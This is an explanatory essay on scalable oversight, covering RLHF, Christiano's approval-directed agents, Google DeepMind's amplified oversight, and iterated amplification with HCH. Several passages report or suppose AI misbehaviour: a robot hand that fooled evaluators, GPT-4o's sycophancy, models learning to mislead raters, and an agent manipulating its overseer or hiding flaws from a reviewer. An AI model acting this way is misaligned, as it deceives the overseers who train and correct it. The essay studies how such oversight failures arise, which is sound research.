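# The Idealised Human Overseer: How Far Extra Computing Power, AI Assistants, Time and Hindsight Can Replace Expert Judgement of AI

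## Why is an ordinary human judge not enough?

In AI safety research, the idealised human overseer is an imagined judge who assesses an AI system's work under better conditions than any real person has. An overseer here is the person, alone or with helpers, whose judgement of an AI's outputs developers use to train or check it. The idealised version has some or all of four enhancements: much more computing power (which could mean many copies of the person working at once), capable AI assistants, long deliberation, and knowledge of how things turned out. Many plans for training advanced AI aim at the judgement such a person would give, because developers use ordinary human judgement today and mistakes in it can affect the AI.

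### How human ratings train an AI

Many goals are hard to write down, even though people can recognise when they have been met. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is unclear how to write a formula that uses the robot's sensor readings to reward a well-scrambled egg, but a person can compare two attempts and pick the better one. The paper's method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), builds on that ability.

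1. The AI acts, at first more or less at random, and a person compares pairs of short clips of its behaviour.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which clip the person will prefer.
3. The AI practises by trial and error, adjusting itself to raise the score that the reward model gives it.

The reward model assigns each clip a number r, and the gap between two numbers determines how likely the person is to prefer one clip to the other:

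P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the model predicts that the person will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Chess ratings work the same way. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. The predicted probability therefore never rises above 95%.

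The reward model saves a great deal of human effort. The contractors in these experiments took three to five seconds per comparison and gave feedback on less than 1% of the AI's interactions with its surroundings. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 judgements, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Those judgements took the evaluator less than an hour, while the program built up about 70 hours of simulated experience. For nearly all of its training, then, the AI is rewarded according to a prediction of human judgement.

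Chatbot developers use the same procedure with written answers instead of video clips. When a program can check the result, for example by running tests on a piece of code, nobody needs to rate it. But developers still use human comparisons. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that paid workers help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks.

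### What the AI learns when the rater is wrong

OpenAI identified the main limitation of training AI on human feedback in 2017, when it wrote that the method is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct". One of its simulated robots was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera. This made it look as if it was gripping the object, and the evaluators approved. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth.

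Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, traces it to a flaw that the designers did not foresee in their specification, such as the reward signal. The AI need not want to deceive anyone, because trial and error finds whatever scores well, which in this case was putting a hand in front of the camera.

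Only some human errors do this kind of damage. A rater who occasionally presses the wrong button adds noise, which averages out over many comparisons and falls within the 10% allowance. But when most raters make a mistake in the same direction, the reward model learns it as part of what people want. A familiar example is favouring long answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that raters often find complex answers hard to evaluate. Models in training learn to give longer answers because these reliably earn higher scores, whether or not they are more accurate. Shah and colleagues suggest that this may start because people value informative answers, which tend to be long, and a tired rater who cannot assess the content may fall back on length alone.

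In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to the company's early diagnosis in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, including a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Before launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI went with the users. It began withdrawing the update three days after release. The expert testers had judged the model more accurately than the users had.

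It is less clear how strongly paid raters, as opposed to the users of an app, push a model towards misleading answers. In the best-known experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that RLHF made models more convincing to human evaluators on reading questions and programming problems, but not more often right. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-ran part of the work in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious bugs. The code cut the stories used for the reading questions so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer held enough information to settle the answer, and the reward model did not see the story at all. After they restored the text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing.

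The failed replication covered only one setting and left out the human judges, and the replicators accept that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead. Their result therefore mostly casts doubt on the size of the reported effect. It also shows how much a judge's access to the evidence matters, because a judge who has never seen the story can only reward an argument for sounding right.

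### Too much work, and work that is too hard

Rating an AI's work makes sense as long as judging the work is easier than doing it. Scalable oversight is the research field that deals with cases where judging has itself become the difficulty, and its two standard definitions describe slightly different problems.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight" with the example of an office-cleaning robot. Its designers might want to judge the robot by how happy the user would be "if the user spent a few hours looking at the result in detail". The user is able to make that judgement but doesn't have hours to spare for every training example, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that sweeps the mess under a rug would pass the quick check but fail the detailed inspection.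 The paper describes the problem as "how to ensure safe behavior even given limited access to the true objective function".

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as supervising AI systems that may "outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". When they do, giving a human overseer more time might not help, because the overseer lacks knowledge or ability that the AI has.

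Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that people think too much about the second situation. He thinks the more central case is one where humans could understand any particular action of an AI if they investigated it for long enough, but there are far too many actions to investigate. A developer must therefore set an oversight budget per action. If a laboratory needs verdicts on a million actions and can pay for 10,000 hours of review, each action gets 36 seconds. Even able reviewers will miss any problem that takes longer than that to notice. Shlegeris concedes that the distinction between the two situations disappears for actions so subtle that checking a single one would use up the budget of the whole AI project. But he finds it implausible that the first dangerous models, which may not be much smarter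 than people, will act that subtly.

The comments under the essay define "understand" more precisely with an example from programming. An AI submits a change to a code base, and a reviewer has to rate it and make sure it doesn't open a security hole. The reviewer needs to know what the change was for, how the relevant code works and what the AI tested. They must be able to tell how good the change is, but they don't need to know the best possible solution.

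Events since then favour Shlegeris's emphasis, at least in software. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more, and they expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work beyond expert understanding. Work beyond expert understanding remains the harder problem, though, and it needs a different remedy. Extra hours or extra reviewers can deal with a backlog, but they do much less for a reviewer who would not recognise the flaw on reading it.

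### A contract of several thousand pages

Shah and colleagues give an example that can illustrate both problems. An AI has written a legal contract several thousand pages long, and someone must check that it does what the people who ordered it intended. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time, so making just one of the many judgements that training requires would be too much work. Shah and colleagues present only this problem, but the task would also be too hard if the reviewer were not a lawyer, or if some clauses depended on a field of law that nobody available had mastered.

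Each enhancement would help the reviewer in a different way. With enough computing power, thousands of copies of the reviewer could each read a few pages closely and pass on what they found. An AI assistant could point to the few lines that seem to contain a flaw, so the reviewer would only have to decide whether they do. With more time, one person could read everything, look up unfamiliar law and reconsider first impressions. With hindsight, the reviewer would know which clauses later led to a dispute and how it was resolved.

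Expert judgement is the usual standard for whether any of this works. Bowman and colleagues describe expert evaluators as people who have all the skills or knowledge they need to oversee a system on a given task, and who make a good-faith effort to do so. Their non-experts also understand the task and mean well, but lack some crucial skill or knowledge. Expertise in this sense depends on both the person and the task, so a specialist in property law may be a non-expert on the contract's tax clauses.

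Expert judgement also has to be careful, and a professional title does not guarantee that. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, collects examples of qualified people who missed mistakes. In one American case, a lawyer failed to catch citations to non-existent court decisions before filing them, and the trial court relied on them in an order that an appeals court later vacated. In clinical documentation, AI-written summaries contained invented material in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A doctor who checks a handful will probably see nothing wrong, but at those rates, 10,000 cases would include about 147 with invented material and 345 with omissions.

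Hiring experts and having them work slowly is a good approach for a small number of important decisions, but training needs far more judgements than that. Christiano and colleagues already considered direct human feedback on every step "prohibitively expensive" when the raters were contractors who watched clips of a second or two. Experts are scarcer, and a legal contract takes longer to judge than a short clip. Past a certain level of difficulty, nobody is qualified to judge the work. Bowman and colleagues therefore want methods that would eventually make experts unnecessary, so that people could soundly oversee systems that outperform the best experts.

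### The target and the procedure

The phrase "a human with better tools and more time" can describe a target for training. Shah and colleagues set such a target for amplified oversight, Google DeepMind's version of scalable oversight. They aim for feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all the AI's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. The target makes sense even if nobody is ever in that position, just as we can ask what a cleaning robot's user would think after hours of inspecting the office, even if the user never does the inspection.

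The other, amplification, is a procedure that somebody must actually carry out. It can be any procedure that makes an overseer's judgement better than the same person's unaided judgement. For example, a second AI could mark suspicious lines in the contract for a lawyer to rule on. A procedure that only lifts a reviewer from very bad to fairly bad still counts as amplification, though the result may be far from the target.

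Suppose the assistant marks ten passages, and the lawyer finds them all harmless and signs, but the flaw is in an eleventh passage that neither of them noticed. The procedure has approved a contract that the idealised overseer, who misses nothing the AI knew when it wrote the text, would have rejected. A system trained on the lawyer's signature learns from this mistaken approval, as the robot hand did from the evaluators who could not judge depth. The idealised overseer's verdicts could also be the wrong target, in which case even a procedure that reproduced them exactly would not help.

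## What exactly is the idealised overseer?

Developers must specify the idealised overseer before they can say how far a real procedure falls short of it. That means deciding what extra resources the overseer has, what they know about the AI, and how they turn an opinion into a rating. Proposals differ on all three, and the differences can change which action an AI takes.

### Arthur and Hugh

Paul Christiano, who later led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, gave an early definition of the idealised overseer in December 2014. His essay *Approval-directed agents* describes a human called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Before each step, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate every available action "if he considered it at length". Arthur then takes the action x with the highest expected rating, E[R(x)], where R(x) is the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give x and E means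 the average over everything Arthur is unsure of.

Arthur only predicts how Hugh would rate each action, so Hugh doesn't have to rate it himself. Arthur can therefore predict the ratings of a hypothetical Hugh who has resources the real one lacks. Christiano lists powerful computers, many assistants, very long periods of time and the benefit of hindsight. Even if Arthur makes billions of small choices each second, the hypothetical Hugh can consider every one in depth.

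The simplest way to specify such a Hugh is in ordinary language. Christiano imagines a system that can assign a probability to any sentence, and asks it how good Hugh would say an action is if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Such a system was hypothetical in 2014, but today's chatbots will answer the question about any action a user describes, although a fluent answer may be a poor prediction of what Hugh would say. Christiano suggests a few hours because this is close to ordinary life, whereas very long reflection might change what Hugh cares about.

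Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two sets a limit:

quality of decisions ≤ min(Arthur's ability, Hugh's ability)

Rohin Shah, first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, used chess to illustrate this limit in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2018). An agent that plays the moves Hugh most approves of will probably lose to Garry Kasparov, however well it could have played on its own. But the formula refers to the enhanced Hugh, so extra resources raise the limit. If he rates the agent's choices about which lines of play to explore, instead of only its final move, he could oversee much better chess than he plays. The formula doesn't limit how badly Arthur can do, and Arthur can do worse than both of them if it mispredicts Hugh's ratings or if Hugh rates badly.

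### Why rate actions instead of outcomes?

Most work on AI safety at the time assumed a goal-directed agent, which starts from a desired outcome and works out how to bring it about. An overseer who evaluated outcomes directly might have to assess the entire future of the universe. Hugh only has to assess the next action, which is more realistic for the overseer of a fairly simple AI.

Christiano also wants to avoid locking in early mistakes. An agent with the wrong goal might never correct it, but Arthur would change its way of reasoning, or even its overseer, if Hugh approved of the change. Designers could then postpone hard decisions until they knew more. A follow-up essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, compares Arthur with an agent that maximises a utility function, a formal measure of how good each outcome is. Some researchers thought they had to solve deep philosophical problems about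 rational agency before they could describe what they wanted such an agent to do. Christiano thinks approval might avoid those problems, and counts this in its favour.

He also expected failures to be milder than those of an agent with the wrong goal, which has a reason to hide the problem. If Hugh is apathetic and rates proposals superficially, Arthur should behave half-heartedly, and somebody will soon notice.

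The evidence from real training is mixed. Neither GPT-4o nor the simulated robot hand was fully an approval-directed agent, but people's approval shaped both. OpenAI soon noticed GPT-4o's flattery, as Christiano would expect. But when people judged the robot hand superficially, it learned behaviour that hid its failure from them, rather than just making a half-hearted attempt.

Developers still work on the idea of rating actions. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about a training method called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). The AI looks only one step ahead, and the overseer's approval has to account for anything beyond that.

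### Strengthening the overseer and the agent together

A weak overseer holds back a strong agent, so Christiano proposes strengthening both together. Developers begin with a simple agent and an ordinary human overseer. The agent helps with oversight, for example by giving advice, and the improved overseer then supervises a somewhat stronger agent, which can give better help.

Suppose Hugh scores 10 and Arthur 8 on an invented scale of ability. With Arthur's help, Hugh's score rises to 12, enough to oversee a new Arthur who scores 11. With the new Arthur's help, it may rise to 15. Hugh never has to judge an agent more able than he is with his current assistant's help.

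Shah finds this attractive. In the newsletter he argues that a goal-directed agent needs an extremely intelligent overseer, because even a slightly wrong goal can do damage. An approval-directed agent may need an overseer only slightly smarter than itself, who can correct its mistakes as they come up.

The plan assumes that each overseer will approve of handing over to a more capable one and can recognise a real improvement. The scores of 12 and 15 depend on the second assumption. If Arthur's help makes Hugh more confident without making him more accurate, Hugh is still at 10 while everyone treats him as a 12, and the next Arthur is already more capable than he is.

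### Google DeepMind's two conditions

Shah and colleagues reach a similar ideal from a different principle, which they call informed oversight. They define misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. They argue that developers could rule this out if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs, and if they were always correct to endorse those outputs.

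"Knew" here includes habits that training has built into the AI but that the AI could not describe, much as a person may have unconscious biases. An honest explanation from the AI would therefore not be enough on its own.

Amplified oversight is a less ambitious version of the same principle, which applies it to a single input and the AI's output. The aim is feedback as good as a human could give if that human

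1. understood all the reasons why the AI produced the output, and
2. had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision.

Amplified oversight gives up two things. First, good feedback on one output does not guarantee good behaviour on the next, so Shah and colleagues add a separate step in which developers train the AI on a wider range of situations. Second, informed oversight requires a correct verdict, whereas amplified oversight requires only unlimited reflection, and a person could reflect forever and still be wrong. Shah and colleagues accept that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and suggest modelling the bias and correcting for it if it proves important. The corrected target would no longer be quite what the person would say.

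Neither version covers harm that the AI did not foresee. Suppose an AI designs a new chemical compound, and nobody, including the AI, knows that it is dangerous. An overseer who understands all the AI's reasons will see nothing wrong with the compound. Shah and colleagues class such cases as mistakes and leave them to other methods, such as careful release in stages. Christiano's Hugh would reject the compound if he had hindsight, so the two idealised overseers can give opposite verdicts on the same output.

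### What each proposal adds

To compare the proposals, let J(x; c, a, t, o) be the judgement of an item x, such as an action or a contract, by an overseer with computing power c, assistants a, time t and knowledge o of how things turned out. The contractors who compared video clips had a few seconds and no assistants. An idealised overseer's judgement is the same function with some of c, a, t and o increased, perhaps without limit.

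Understanding the AI's reasons has no letter of its own, because it is something the overseer achieves with the help of other resources. Shah and colleagues hope to achieve it mainly through a, by using AI to bring those reasons to light. They describe several procedures:

- **Critique:** an AI critic points out mistakes in another AI's answer.
- **Debate:** two copies of an AI compete to point out flaws in each other's answers, and a human judges.
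- **Iterated amplification:** a human builds an answer to a hard question from answers to easier ones.
- **Recursive reward modelling:** developers first train helpers on simpler tasks. To help someone rate a fantasy novel, according to the *Alignment Newsletter*, the helpers might summarise the plot and assess the prose.

The table compares these with the targets, including HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an imagined tree of copies of one person who consult one another. A dash means the definition does not call for more of that resource.

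| Proposal | Target or procedure | Computing power (c) | Assistants (a) | Time (t) | Outcome (o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agent, simple version | Target | – | – | A few hours | – |
| Approval-directed agent, enhanced version | Target | Powerful computers | Many | Very long | Known |
| HCH | Target | Enough to run the copies | Unlimited copies of the person | – | – |
| Amplified oversight | Target | – | Enough to reveal the AI's reasons | Unlimited | – |
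| Critique | Procedure | – | A critic | – | – |
| Debate | Procedure | – | Two opposing AIs | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | Procedure | – | AIs that answer sub-questions | – | – |
| Recursive reward modelling | Procedure | – | Helpers trained on simpler tasks | – | – |

All four procedures add assistants, but none by itself gives the judge more time or knowledge of the outcome, so the assistants have to make up for the missing time. The target refers to what the judge would conclude after unlimited reflection, and an experiment in which a critic helps a lawyer for ten minutes doesn't directly test that.

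The four resources also don't specify how the overseer turns what they know into a number. In one of Christiano's examples, that step determines what the AI does.

### A bridge that may collapse

Arthur is considering whether to drive across a bridge. It estimates a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and it believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Christiano asks what happens if Hugh always gives the best action a rating of 1 and every other action 0. Add a detour as the alternative. If the bridge holds, crossing was best, and if it collapses, the detour was best. Arthur's expected ratings are then:

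- crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- detour: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Arthur crosses, accepting a 1-in-100 chance of disaster to avoid a short delay. Here, the overseer's extra knowledge makes the AI's decision worse. If Hugh shared Arthur's uncertainty, he would think the detour was better and rate it 1 and crossing 0, and Arthur would take the detour.

Christiano offers two remedies and thinks Hugh should probably use both. One is to judge the decision by what Arthur knew at the time, and rate crossing highly only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. The other is to grade each outcome by how good it is. For example, a safe crossing might earn 1, a collapse 0, and a detour 0.999, because a delay does little harm. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now has 0.999, so Arthur takes the detour. With these ratings, Arthur will cross only if it puts the chance of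 collapse below 1 in 1,000.

Graded ratings must be very precise. A rating of 0.999 for the detour means Hugh considers a collapse 1,000 times as bad as the delay. If he considers it a million times as bad, he has to give the detour 0.999999. A person who rates in steps of 0.01 cannot express either view. The nearest choices are 0.99, which leaves Arthur indifferent between the detour and a bridge with a 1% risk of collapse, and 1, which stops it from crossing any bridge with the slightest chance of collapse.

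Judging by what Arthur knew avoids these tiny differences. But Hugh then needs to understand what Arthur was thinking and which possibilities it considered, which is close to Google DeepMind's first condition. A full definition of the idealised overseer must therefore specify both what the overseer knows and how they rate, including whether they judge the decision or the result.

### Could Arthur find actions that fool Hugh?

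Even an enhanced Hugh will make some mistakes, and high average accuracy gives little protection against them because Arthur selects for them by taking whichever action Hugh rates highest. Suppose Arthur considers a million actions, and one in every 100,000 is a bad action that Hugh rates above all the good ones. Hugh gets 99.999% of the ratings right, but the top ten actions on the list are bad, and Arthur takes one of them.

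*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) raises this problem for AIs trained on an assisted human's approval. Such an AI has a direct incentive to fool the human, perhaps with ideas that sound convincing but are useless. Hubinger compares this with training an AI to imitate the assisted human's answers. Perfect imitation would produce HCH, which contains only humans, while perfect approval training would produce a mixture of humans and AIs that try to please them, whose safety is much harder to guarantee.

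Approval also has an advantage, because people often recognise good ideas they could not have produced. Hubinger notes that a human could settle on an answer before seeing the AI's, then rate the AI by how close its answer is to the human's. That would remove much of the incentive to persuade, but it would also penalise the AI for giving a better answer than the human's.

Christiano answers the objection by applying approval inside Arthur as well. Looking for errors in Hugh's ratings is itself an action, and Hugh would not approve of it. If Arthur chose each step of its reasoning by how highly Hugh would rate it, it would never search for those errors. Arthur can't choose every step this way, because predicting Hugh's approval itself takes computation, so at the lowest levels it has to follow fixed instructions and rules of thumb. Christiano thought the most important question for further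 research was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent this way without goals appearing inside it.

Arthur might also raise its ratings by changing Hugh. Suppose Hugh would give 0.9 to doing nothing and 0.1 to manipulating him, while a manipulated Hugh would give 0.2 and 1. An agent that simply seeks high ratings compares 0.9 with 1 and manipulates him. Arthur works differently, because it predicts which Hugh will do the rating and then compares both actions by that prediction. The result depends on what it expects:

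| Arthur's estimate that Hugh will have been manipulated | Expected rating for doing nothing | Expected rating for manipulating Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.27 | 0.91 |

Arthur will either manipulate Hugh or leave him alone, whichever it expects to do. Christiano conceded this weakness to critics and relied more on two other protections. Developers can restrict Arthur to actions too small to manipulate anyone in a single step, and Hugh can rate each action as he would if it had not happened. But it is difficult to rate an action as small as a single footstep without knowing where the agent is going.

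Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, gives a simpler version of the defence, taken from the researcher Abram Demski. The present Hugh, whom nobody has manipulated, evaluates the AI's plans. A plan to brainwash him looks bad to him now, even if he would be pleased afterwards. Byrnes compares this to someone who takes pride in being honest and would love the approval of a mentor they admire, but would not want to get it by tricking the mentor into thinking them honest.

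Byrnes sees two unsolved problems. First, an AI might need to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so it would have to use a learned imitation of Hugh, which may approve plans that the real Hugh would reject. Second, the present Hugh can't evaluate a plan in a science he doesn't understand, which is the weaker-of-two limit again. Byrnes doesn't think Christiano's later training methods solve either problem, and he has no solution of his own.

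Asking the present Hugh protects him from plans that would change him later, but not from a plan that misleads him while he is reading it. Shah's answer in the newsletter is an overseer slightly smarter than the agent, who notices when the agent makes a mistake or pushes a rule of thumb too far. This works only if the agent has no information that the overseer lacks. Otherwise, an AI that knows one clause of a contract is void could get the contract past a smarter lawyer who doesn't know this. Shah assumed in 2018 that somebody would solve this problem, and in 2025 Shah and colleagues made the solution the first of the two conditions in their definition. That condition protects the idealised overseer from concealment by definition, but a real overseer is protected only as far as some procedure can reveal the AI's reasons.

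## What does extra computing power add?

Extra computing power improves a person's judgement only if the computer does part of the judging. A faster computer alone doesn't make a lawyer a better judge of contracts, but it could help by running many copies of a model that has learned to answer questions roughly as the lawyer would. The best-known plan for this is iterated amplification, which aims to approximate HCH, the imagined tree of copies of one person.

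### Iterated amplification, step by step

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed the method for tasks "beyond human scale", which no single person can do or judge. One of their examples is comparing two designs for a city's public transport. Developers could train an AI to imitate human judgements of the designs, but those judgements may be poor. They could also train it to predict how well a design works in the long run, but each new piece of data would arrive after a ten-year delay.

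Iterated amplification starts with a human expert, H, and a model, X, that answers at random.

1. H receives a question and splits it into easier ones. For the transport designs, H might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each.
2. Copies of X answer the sub-questions.
3. H combines their answers into an answer to the original question. This takes value judgements, such as how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones.
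4. Developers train X to predict the combined answers, so that it can give similar ones directly. Researchers call this step distillation.
5. The process starts again with the improved X.

In the early rounds X's answers are useless, so H can answer only the questions that don't require X's help, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then take on slightly harder questions, because X handles the simple parts. X has to learn what makes a good answer from the way H splits questions and combines the results, because nobody gives it a formula.

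The splitting can be very wasteful and still give X something to learn from, as long as ten copies working together do even 10% better than one copy alone. Ten rounds of 10% gains would make X about 2.6 times as good on an invented scale if distillation lost nothing. If each distillation lost 5%, X would end up about 1.6 times as good, and if it lost more than about 9%, X would get worse with every round. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), a guide that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the procedure as two steps forward and one step back.

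In practice, Christiano and his co-authors trained a second model to predict how H would split questions and combine answers, and used it to produce X's training data. H supplied only enough examples to keep that model up to date. The overseer in most rounds is therefore an imitation of the expert, and X can inherit the imitation's mistakes too.

Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to ratings. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) start with an agent trained on ordinary human feedback. That agent helps the user evaluate a second agent's work on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. At each stage the developers train a reward model on the assisted ratings, whereas the 2018 version of iterated amplification trains X to imitate answers. Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating a result is easier than producing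 it for many of the tasks people care about. They note that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer is as hard as finding it, but they expect it to hold again if the user also asks for an explanation.

### A tree of 19,531 copies

If distillation were perfect, X would answer exactly as H would with copies of X to consult, and each copy would answer as H would with further copies. This is HCH, which Christiano describes in *Humans Consulting HCH* as his best precisely specified model of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he also calls it "a pretty problematic model".

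The number of people in the tree grows very quickly. If each person puts five sub-questions to copies, and the tree has six levels below the first person, it contains

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531 people.

If each person works for an hour, one question takes nearly ten working years in total, at 2,000 hours a year. The answer could still be ready in seven hours if everyone on the same level worked at once.

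During training, each round of iterated amplification splits a question only once, so nobody would run this whole tree. The deeper levels exist only in what X has already learned. The trained model may also solve problems in a completely different way from the tree. Hubinger points out that training reaches HCH only in the limit of infinite data, model size and training time. Any real model therefore only approximates HCH, and how closely is unknown.

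Errors accumulate even in the ideal tree. If each of the 19,531 people does their part correctly 99.99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the final answer, the tree is right only about 14% of the time. At 99.9% it would almost never be right. With real questions, a mistake doesn't always spoil the answer, because the person combining five answers can notice that one doesn't fit, but large trees still need some way to catch mistakes.

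One way to use extra computing power is to put the same question to several copies of the overseer and take the majority answer. If each copy is right 80% of the time, a majority of eleven copies is right almost 99% of the time. Christiano calls this kind of improvement reliability amplification, and Zhu lists it among the things the plan needs. But the calculation assumes that the copies err independently. If a lawyer misunderstands a point of tax law, eleven copies of that lawyer will all misunderstand it. Similarly, averaging many scores from the same AI judge doesn't remove a bias that the scores share, just as averaging human ratings doesn't remove a bias that the raters share.

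How the person at the top splits the question also matters. If each copy gets one page of a 3,000-page contract, the copies may find every flaw that fits on a page, but they will miss a clause on page 40 that contradicts one on page 2,100. Checking every pair of pages would take about 4.5 million comparisons. A sensible overseer would first ask for a list of what each page covers, then compare only the related pages. That avoids most of the comparisons, but it relies on whoever writes the list to recognise which details will matter later.

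### What the experiments tested

Christiano and his co-authors tried iterated amplification on five small computational problems. They increased the size of each problem from 8 to 64 as the model improved.

| Task | What the model had to work out | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable whose definition depends on other variables | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated up to 63 times | 7,000 |
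| Wildcard search | The sum of a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label that belongs to the group containing a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |

The shuffling task shows how the splitting works. To find where a card ends up after 32 identical shuffles, H asks X where it is after 16, and then where a card in that position goes after another 16. X learns to answer those questions from cases with eight shuffles, which it learns from cases with four. The learning starts with cases of two or three shuffles, which H can settle without X by looking up a single shuffle two or three times.

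Iterated amplification solved all five tasks. It needed at most modestly more training steps than ordinary training on correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, whereas iterated amplification called on H between 6,000 and 24,000 times. H only had to show how to split a problem, which is much easier to learn than how to solve it.

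However, the researchers replaced the human expert, H, with a hand-written program that always split the questions correctly, and they acknowledge that the experiments "don't shed any light" on whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. The result does show that the training loop can work without anyone supplying correct answers to the hard questions. This had been uncertain because X learns from a target that keeps changing as X improves.

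Ought, a research organisation, studied that part of the problem using human workers. In this approach, called factored cognition, many people each do a small piece of the thinking, and none of them needs to see the whole. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives each worker 15 minutes and allows a procedure at most n workers to solve a task. The sample tasks include deciding how to invest $100,000 for the greatest social good and writing a paper that substantially advances research on language processing.

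The simplest procedure hands the whole task to one worker and returns whatever they write. Ought treats such simple ideas as building blocks that are not enough for non-trivial problems. Iterated amplification needs a procedure whose answers keep improving as n rises, well beyond what a worker can do in one 15-minute turn. At 15 minutes each, the tree of 19,531 people would spend a total of about two and a half working years on a question. If the answers stop improving after the first few workers, the rest of that time is wasted.

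### Do many short efforts add up to one long one?

A person who works on a problem for ten years learns things in the first year that they use in the ninth. Thousands of people with an hour each may not be able to do the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks they can't, at least not safely. MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* contains his objections and Christiano's replies.

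Yudkowsky's test case is a system made of copies of a clever person who knows only arithmetic. Each copy works for one day, long enough to learn some algebra. Yudkowsky asks how any number of copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that depends on advanced calculus. A copy could leave notes for the next, but the next would have to spend its own day understanding them, and a day is too short to get from arithmetic to calculus.

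The copies could still follow written rules that they don't understand, much as a person can carry out a computer program by hand. A large enough group could run any program this way, including one that invents the technique. Yudkowsky thinks this would defeat the purpose, because kind and honest workers can't steer a design towards good ends if none of them understands it. He calls such a system a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about an English speaker who produces Chinese replies by following rules for manipulating symbols. The man similarly can't use those replies to order the food he likes, because he doesn't know what they mean.

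Christiano agrees that a system made of well-meaning parts can behave badly. He thinks this happens when something in the system searches for results that nobody intended. He wants to start with agents that contain no such search and combine them in ways that don't introduce one. If the combination does introduce one, he accepts that "we're back to square one". He says the remaining disagreement is about how far thinking can be split up, and suggests settling it with experiments on simple tasks where the two of them would predict different results.

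Zhu offers an argument on Christiano's side. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. Suppose also that someone with an IQ of 160 could achieve in 100 years what the first person achieves in one, and that the same holds from 160 to 140 and from 140 to 120. Someone with an IQ of 120 could then prove the theorem in

2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2 billion years.

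People have poor intuitions about what anyone could do in two billion years, so Zhu thinks we should not be too confident that an ordinary person would fail. In theory, HCH can easily provide that much time. If each person works for an hour and asks five sub-questions, a tree with 18 levels below the first person is enough.

The argument depends on every exchange rate being finite. If a person with an IQ of 120 would never make some step, however long they worked, the argument fails at that step. Christiano accepts that such limits exist. Zhu reports that he thinks chimpanzees cannot reason their way to arbitrary conclusions but most people above some level of intelligence can. The calculation also assumes one person who retains what they learn over two billion years, whereas Yudkowsky's objection is about people who start afresh every day. A person with an hour or a day might be below the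 limit even if the same person with a lifetime is above it.

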